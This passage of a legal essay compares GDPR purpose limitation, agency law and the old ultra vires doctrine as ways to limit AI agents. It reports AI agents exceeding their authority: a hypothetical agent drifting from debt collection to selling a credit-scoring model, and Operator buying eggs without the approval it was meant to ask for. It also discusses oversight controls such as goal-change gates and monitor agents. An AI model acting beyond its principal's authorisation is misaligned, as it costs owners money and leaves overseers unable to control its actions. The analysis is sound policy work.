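Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier proposed closing that gap in January 2024, before the final text of the EU's AI Act was public. Their example is a hospital research group that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered to improve psychiatric care. An insurance company could later obtain the model and use it on people who call for a quote.

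The callers never gave the hospital any data, and the patients may suffer no harm themselves, so a rule that protects only the patients misses the main danger, which is to the callers. The insurer would need a legal ground, such as consent, to assess the callers, but people who need insurance may feel they have to give it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to control the model before it reaches the insurer.

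They would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. A matching rule for datasets would require anyone who trains a model to prove the original purpose of the data, even if the data are now anonymous. The insurer could then neither buy the hospital's model nor train its own on the hospital's recordings.

Developers would also have to assess in advance how others might misuse the model, including in ways the developers never intended. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model in a public database. They would need an authority's permission before releasing such a model for anyone to download. The authority could instead require "hosted access", where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may use it and for what.

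The proposal would probably stop the heating firm's agent at step seven. The firm collected payment records to bill its customers, so it couldn't sell a model trained on them to other businesses, even if nobody could recover a customer's details from the model. The proposal would arguably also forbid training the model in step six.

The proposal is much harder to apply to the language model that runs the agent, because its training data include text that people wrote for many different reasons. A strict reading would leave the model with hardly any permitted uses, while a purpose like "answering questions and carrying out tasks" would exclude almost nothing. The ICO met the same difficulty with general-purpose models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes refer to "compatible purposes" rather than the same purpose, which would soften the rule but bring back the judgements they consider unreliable.

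### When the agent applies the test to itself

Software can pause an agent to allow a compatibility assessment under Article 6(4), contrary to the claim in National Law Review that an agent "cannot pause mid-execution" for one. A gateway like Zhu and Wang's can hold any request while checking it, and Navaie recommends in his IAPP article a "goal-change gate" that stops an agent when it proposes to widen its task.

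The harder problem is how often the agent has to apply the test. A company might consider a new use for its customer records a few times a year, with a lawyer and several weeks to decide. An agent may have to consider one every few seconds. If it judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

The agent also has an interest in the result of the test, or at least a goal that one result would serve. The GDPR has always had a similar problem, because it leaves the first assessment to the controller. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider that a weakness even with human controllers, and call the factors used in the assessment "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary".

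The law relies on accountability to correct for this. The firm must be able to show that it complied, an authority can examine its reasons, and the firm can't blame the agent.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) draws a stricter conclusion from the duty to build data protection into systems. It argues that organisations must use technical means to stop an agent from going beyond what they expect, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions isn't enough. It also warns that correcting an autonomous system that behaves badly is still a research topic.

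Accountability gives the firm a reason to be careful, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgements, and it often comes late. Digi kept an unnecessary test database for almost 18 months, until a hacker found it. The ICO isn't sure that organisations can monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need other agents to supervise them. A supervisor built on the same model might make the same mistakes, so the firm would still need people to check a sample of its decisions.

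### Do agents make the law obsolete?

Minssen and his co-authors think the problem is more fundamental than enforcement. They argue that data protection law assumes a human controller who decides beforehand what to collect and how to use it, whereas an agent's path is unpredictable by design. They also think agents undermine the distinction between personal and non-personal data, because an agent can combine apparently anonymous details into information about someone. In their example from the National Law Review version, an agent starts by counting a user's steps with a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition.

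The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* describes a study by the law professor Ana Beduschi, who takes a more moderate view. She considers the GDPR still an appropriate baseline, but says it needs support from wider governance and protection of fundamental rights. As agents become more autonomous, she would rely less on people intervening in individual decisions and more on continuous oversight of the whole system, with the power to adjust or stop it. She also warns that the right to erasure may be hard to enforce once someone's data have influenced an agent's later decisions.

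Others see mainly an engineering problem. Navaie argues that agents need controls that apply the existing principles while the agent runs, not a new theory of privacy. Webber, who also works within the existing rules, warns that drift can change the legal ground for processing and create new duties to inform people.

The critics are right that a notice written before deployment can't describe everything an agent will do. But the agent's purpose can be predictable even when its steps aren't. In Navaie's scheduling example, the user's aim was clear from the start, and the agent went beyond it. The fitness tracker isn't good evidence that purpose limitation is obsolete either. Even if nobody could foresee that the agent would infer a heart condition, the law can still forbid the company to use the inference, or to deploy an agent that makes such inferences uncontrollably.

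National Law Review and Navaie also disagree less in practice than their language suggests. National Law Review recommends replacing static policies with controls that operate at runtime, which is close to what Navaie wants. It goes further than Navaie in recommending that we rethink the passive role of the data subject and keep data on people's own devices where possible.

Existing law is adequate for an agent that collects invoices or schedules appointments, provided that someone builds the controls. The critics are right that there is a gap when the agent's goal is as open-ended as "grow the business". A new data protection statute would fill only part of it, because no statute could specify whether a particular owner would rather borrow money or sell a van.

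### Approving the purpose in stages

The owner could divide an open-ended task into stages and approve a specific purpose for each one. She might begin like this.

| Stage | Purpose | What the agent may use | What it may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out where growth could come from | Sales totals by type of customer, without names | Write a report | After a week |
| 2 | Find out whether landlords want maintenance contracts | Public listings of property companies | Send one approved letter to 20 companies | After a month |
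| 3 | Sell contracts to the companies that reply | Their replies and details of their buildings | Send quotes at approved prices | When each company accepts or declines |

At the start, the owner needs to know only what the agent is trying to find out first, not that it will later write to landlords. Each later stage gets a purpose narrow enough for the close-link and necessity tests to work again, and access granted for the previous stage expires.

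Navaie's IAPP article describes how software could enforce purpose limitation. The agent's current goal would be a record that people can inspect. If the agent proposed a wider goal, the system would check its legal ground and compatibility, then block it, ask for new consent or send it to a person for approval.

Approvals can also drift from the original instruction. An owner who sees only the latest proposal might agree to all seven steps from debt collection to selling a credit-scoring model. Each approval request should therefore show her original instruction next to the new purpose. The system also has to check any use of customer data against the firm's purpose in collecting it.

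The main drawback of review is the time it takes. If the agent proposes 40 changes a week and the owner spends ten minutes on each, she loses almost seven hours, but ten seconds on each would be too little for a real review. The agent may also miss opportunities while it waits, such as a supplier's offer that expires on Sunday. Navaie acknowledges that reviews create queues and need staff, and that a faulty gate can block legitimate work or let violations through. In his IAPP article, he argues that such controls speed up innovation overall by preventing expensive incidents, but he gives no measurements.

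Dividing a task into stages is worth the trouble when changes of direction are rare and important. It suits an agent looking for a new market better than one that adjusts hundreds of prices a day.

### Exploring without acting

Another remedy lets the agent explore more widely but prevents it from using what it finds for or against particular people. European data protection authorities call a similar arrangement for research "functional separation". The 1995 directive required safeguards for research and statistics to rule out using the data to support decisions about individuals. The GDPR's preamble keeps this idea for statistics.

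The firm could use two agents. One would study customer records with names replaced by codes, and could pass on only general findings, such as "cafés with two sites buy more maintenance". The other would contact customers but have no access to those records. It could offer maintenance to cafés that had agreed to receive offers, without knowing what the first agent had read about Anna.

This separation partly solves the problem of discovery, because the exploring agent's purpose can be to learn something without deciding what the firm will do about it. It also prevents an intimate detail from turning directly into a sales tactic. But the exploring agent still reads the data, so the firm would have to start with totals and open individual records only if the totals couldn't answer the question.

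This means the firm can't act on many of the most valuable discoveries. If the first agent learns that Anna is about to open a second café, it can't tell the second agent to offer her a contract. It also can't run its own experiments, such as sending customers two different offers to see which works better, because that would be acting on the customers. In a firm with only 40 customers, even a general finding may identify someone. For example, if only one café in town has two sites, a finding about cafés with two sites identifies its owner.

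The barrier also has to cover whatever the exploring agent produces. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the law gives research special freedom with data but lets companies reuse the resulting models commercially. A credit-scoring model trained by the exploring agent would cause the same problem if the other agent could use it on individual customers.

### Fixed prohibitions

The owner could also forbid certain steps regardless of the goal. Her list might include:

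- borrowing money, or spending more than €500 without approval;
- telling anyone other than the debtor about a debt;
- inferring anything about a customer's health or family;
- changing its own permissions or the record of its actions.

These rules don't weaken as the goal gets broader or more ambitious. The agent doesn't have to weigh any factors, and software can enforce some of the rules exactly. A €500 limit on a bank account blocks a larger payment even if the agent has convinced itself that the payment is essential to growth. A ban on inferences is harder to enforce, because the agent may draw one without recording it.

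Fixed rules sometimes block steps that everyone would want. If Anna asks the firm to send her bills to her accountant, the rule about debts forbids the agent to send him a reminder. The owner can add an exception for people the debtor has named, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and Anna may pay late in the meantime. Similarly, a €500 limit could make the firm miss a good deal on a €600 boiler.

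A list of prohibitions also covers only what the owner has thought of. Her list would let the agent cancel the firm's insurance, which might improve cash flow for months before the harm became clear. She could add a general rule that the agent must ask before doing anything expensive or hard to reverse. That would be safer, but the agent would bring her many more proposals and carry out fewer itself.

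## Two other legal limits on acting for a purpose

Few employees get a list of prohibitions like the one the owner might write for her AI agent. Agency law lets people who act on someone else's behalf fill gaps in their instructions with what they could reasonably believe that person wanted. Company law was once stricter. For about a century, a British company could validly do only what its founding document named as its objects. Neither doctrine depends on personal data, so both cover the money and contracts that purpose limitation leaves out.

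### What a human agent may do

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. Courts often follow it, though it isn't legislation. A person has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to act that way. The authority is express if the principal directly instructed the act, and implied if the act is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency*, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

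A textbook chapter, *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, explains that agents have implied authority because describing every duty would take too much effort and because outsiders would hesitate to deal with an agent whose powers stopped at the literal instructions.

People acting for a principal must give instructions the meaning they know the principal intends. If they don't know that meaning, they must interpret the instructions as a reasonable person in their position would, given the circumstances and their duty of loyalty. A bookkeeper who knows that the owner never threatens customers therefore can't treat "get our overdue invoices paid" as permission to threaten one, even if other firms routinely do.

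Open Casebook also poses a harder problem. Pat, a photographer, lets a business manager, Anne, endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. Anne believes she may not bind Pat in any other way. The back of one cheque carries a printed term that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Depositing cheques is Anne's job, but under the Restatement's test she has no actual authority to give up Pat's claims, because she doesn't believe that Pat wants her to.

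"Necessary" has a looser meaning in agency law than in data protection law. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, since the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget. If the post would have arrived in time, FedEx wasn't necessary in the CJEU's sense, but the boss could be expected to accept the choice.

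Actual authority also ends when the person should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. This is close to asking whether the principal would grant the power again. If Anna Berg's café burns down on Tuesday, Monday's instruction probably no longer covers sending a stern second reminder.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for a principal, if that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a business owner tells customers that her bookkeeper handles all questions about payment, but privately forbids him to give discounts. If he offers one and a customer accepts, the owner probably has to honour it. The bookkeeper has still broken his duty to stay within his actual authority. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others but makes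 them bear the consequences of that choice.

### The proposal to use agency law for AI agents

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, first posted their paper in 2025. They would use agency law "only by analogy", to describe the problems that designers of AI agents have to solve. They don't want courts to treat software as a legal agent.

One reason is that an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, which software can't do. Another is that agency law disciplines people through lost pay, lawsuits and damages, none of which deter a program. Desai and Riedl also fear that companies would use the software's legal status to avoid liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected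 the argument.

They argue that the interfaces through which programs communicate already provide much of the necessary discipline. In their example, a historian asks an AI agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million, and tries to buy it. The historian's card company declines the payment.

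The card limit protects the historian from financial ruin, but it is a crude substitute for limits on what the agent is authorized to buy, because the same card might well have paid for a $4,000 book that she didn't want either.

Their more original proposals concern loyalty and explanation. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl point out that an agent with a $450 limit could be all three and still buy a record player for $350 when another shop sells the same one for $300, because the agent's company earns a commission from the first shop. The agent would have obeyed its instructions, and a purpose test would probably miss the problem too, because the user did ask for a record player. Desai and Riedl would therefore train agents to avoid conflicts of interest and to tell outsiders that an AI agent is acting.

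They would also have an agent explain its plan before it does anything irreversible. Their courier example shows why this could help. The boss had asked for nine, but the imagined confirmation message gives the delivery time as "before 10:00 a.m." A boss who saw the plan beforehand could have caught the later time, along with the price.

Explanations help only if the agent recognises when to give one. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask permission before significant actions, but it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking the *Washington Post* reporter testing it. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about training than the evidence on ordinary tasks justifies. They call training a strong barrier to rogue agents, but their examples are mostly bomb threats and defamation. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested also overstepped during routine work.

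Loyalty is also limited because the agent owes it to the principal. Agency law protects outsiders who make contracts through an agent, but its duty of confidentiality covers the owner's secrets, not Anna's. A perfectly loyal agent might tell Anna's business partner about the debt if the owner wanted it to.

### When a company's purpose limited its powers

The Companies Act 1862 required a company to register a memorandum stating its objects, which it could not later change. People who bought its shares or lent it money could know what business they were financing. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co Ltd v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords decided how strictly the stated objects bound the company.

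Ashbury's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway equipment, and to act as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a railway in Belgium, which Riche was to build. The company later withdrew and Riche sued. The House of Lords read "general contractors" together with the words before it and limited it to contracts connected with engineering, although the phrase alone could cover almost any contract. The agreement was therefore ultra vires (beyond the company's powers) and void, and would have been void even if every shareholder had consented.

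Justice Blackburn had taken the opposite view in the court below. In a passage that legalguide.ie's *Powers* reproduces, he reasoned that a corporation has a general power to make contracts unless the legislature takes it away. He would therefore have allowed the company to pursue activities that its memorandum didn't mention, which the Lords did not. Anyone who configures an AI agent must likewise decide whether to allow steps that the instructions don't mention.

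The courts did allow companies to do things incidental to their objects, but not to enter a new line of business on that basis. In *Attorney-General v Mersey Railway Co*, the House of Lords held that a railway company's incidental powers didn't let it run its own buses from its terminus. The buses would presumably have helped the railway, so being useful to the main business wasn't enough to make an activity incidental.

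### How companies escaped the limit

Companies wrote their own objects, and their lawyers soon began listing more of them. Casemine's summary of *Cotman v. Brougham*, a 1918 House of Lords case, describes a memorandum with thirty heads of objects, including promoting other companies and dealing in their shares. A final clause provided that no head should limit any other, so a court couldn't treat one as the main business and the rest as incidental to it.

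The company was called Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, but it had agreed to underwrite shares in another company and received 17,200 of them. After both companies collapsed, Essequibo's liquidator argued that the deal was beyond its objects, so Essequibo didn't have to contribute to the other company's unpaid capital. The Lords held that the wording covered the deal. They also had to accept the memorandum as valid, because the statute made the registrar's certificate conclusive. Two of the judges complained that such lists of objects defeated the memorandum's purpose of telling shareholders and outsiders what a company did, and suggested that Parliament might reform the law.

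By the 1960s a company could go further and let its directors decide what was incidental. In the Court of Appeal case *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966), City Wall needed £1 million in short-term finance, and Bell Houses, which built housing estates, introduced it to a possible lender. Bell Houses claimed that City Wall had agreed to pay £20,000 for the introduction. On the Friday before a Monday trial, City Wall announced a new defence, that arranging finance for others was outside Bell Houses' objects.

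The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not. Bell Houses' objects included carrying on any other business that the directors believed it could advantageously combine with its existing business. The court held that the directors' honest opinion was enough. In practice this meant the opinion of the chairman, Mr Bell, who controlled the company and had negotiated the deal.

Parliament gradually removed what remained of this rule. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, and exceeding those objects no longer invalidates the company's contract with an outsider. Directors must still observe any restrictions and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given.

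The Court of Appeal had already separated these questions in *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel*, reported in 1986. Rolled Steel had guaranteed another company's debt, which one of Rolled Steel's directors had also guaranteed personally. It had the power to give guarantees, but the directors had used that power for an improper purpose, and British Steel knew enough about this that it couldn't enforce the guarantee. Similarly, an AI agent can have the access rights to take an action but use them for an improper purpose.

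### What the history suggests for agents

The objects rule lost most of its force because companies wrote their own limits and the courts largely accepted them. An AI agent that divided "grow the business" into smaller purposes, and then decided for itself which steps were incidental to them, would be in Mr Bell's position. Requiring the agent to be honest wouldn't help much, because it could sincerely believe that almost anything was good for growth.

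Data protection law also lets the party limited by a purpose write that purpose, but it has two safeguards that the objects rule lacked after *Cotman*. An authority can look past the wording to what the controller is actually doing, and the necessity test still applies if the wording is broad. Rules for agents would need equivalent safeguards that the agent doesn't control.

The comparison is also weak because an agent's purpose normally comes from its owner, who has no reason to help the agent get around it. The owner can change the purpose in seconds, whereas a company in 1875 could not change its objects, so its founders had good reason to draft them broadly.

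The rule was also abolished because it hurt people who had dealt with a company in good faith, such as Riche. Both Essequibo's liquidator and City Wall tried to use it to avoid paying. Software can stop an agent before it takes a forbidden step, so enforcing the limit needn't deprive any outsider of a contract. A purpose limit for agents could therefore be strict without repeating the worst effects of ultra vires.

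| | Purpose limitation | Agency law | Company objects before the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the purpose? | The controller | The principal | The company's founders |
| What counts as incidental? | A new use with a close enough link to the original purpose | What the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done to achieve the objective | What reasonably serves the stated objects, or what the directors honestly think does if the clause says so |
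| Whom does the limit protect? | Data subjects | The principal, and outsiders through apparent authority | Shareholders and creditors |
| What follows an overstep? | Orders, bans or fines | The agent answers to the principal, who may still have to honour the deal | The contract is void |
| How does it cope with broad wording? | Authorities can reject it or look at the real purpose | It gives the agent more discretion, but the duties of loyalty and care remain | Badly, once courts accepted long lists |

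### Accepting €400 for a €600 invoice

Suppose Anna says that part of the firm's work was faulty and offers to pay €400 of her €600 bill today if the firm drops the rest. The AI agent is about to accept. For the comparison, assume that the firm is a company whose only stated object is to maintain heating systems, and that agency law applies to the AI agent as it would to a bookkeeper.

Purpose limitation gives the agent no reason to refuse. The agent needs only the invoice and Anna's message, which she sent to settle the bill. The old objects rule wouldn't stop it either, because settling a customer's account is incidental to maintaining her heating.

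Under agency law, the agent should ask the owner first, unless the firm regularly settles complaints this way. The owner wanted the invoices paid, and giving up €200 is a different decision from collecting €600. If the agent accepts without asking, the owner may still lose the €200. For instance, if she had told customers that the agent can agree payment arrangements, Anna could reasonably rely on its answer.

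The owner can solve the problem by approving the settlement, because the limit protects her money.
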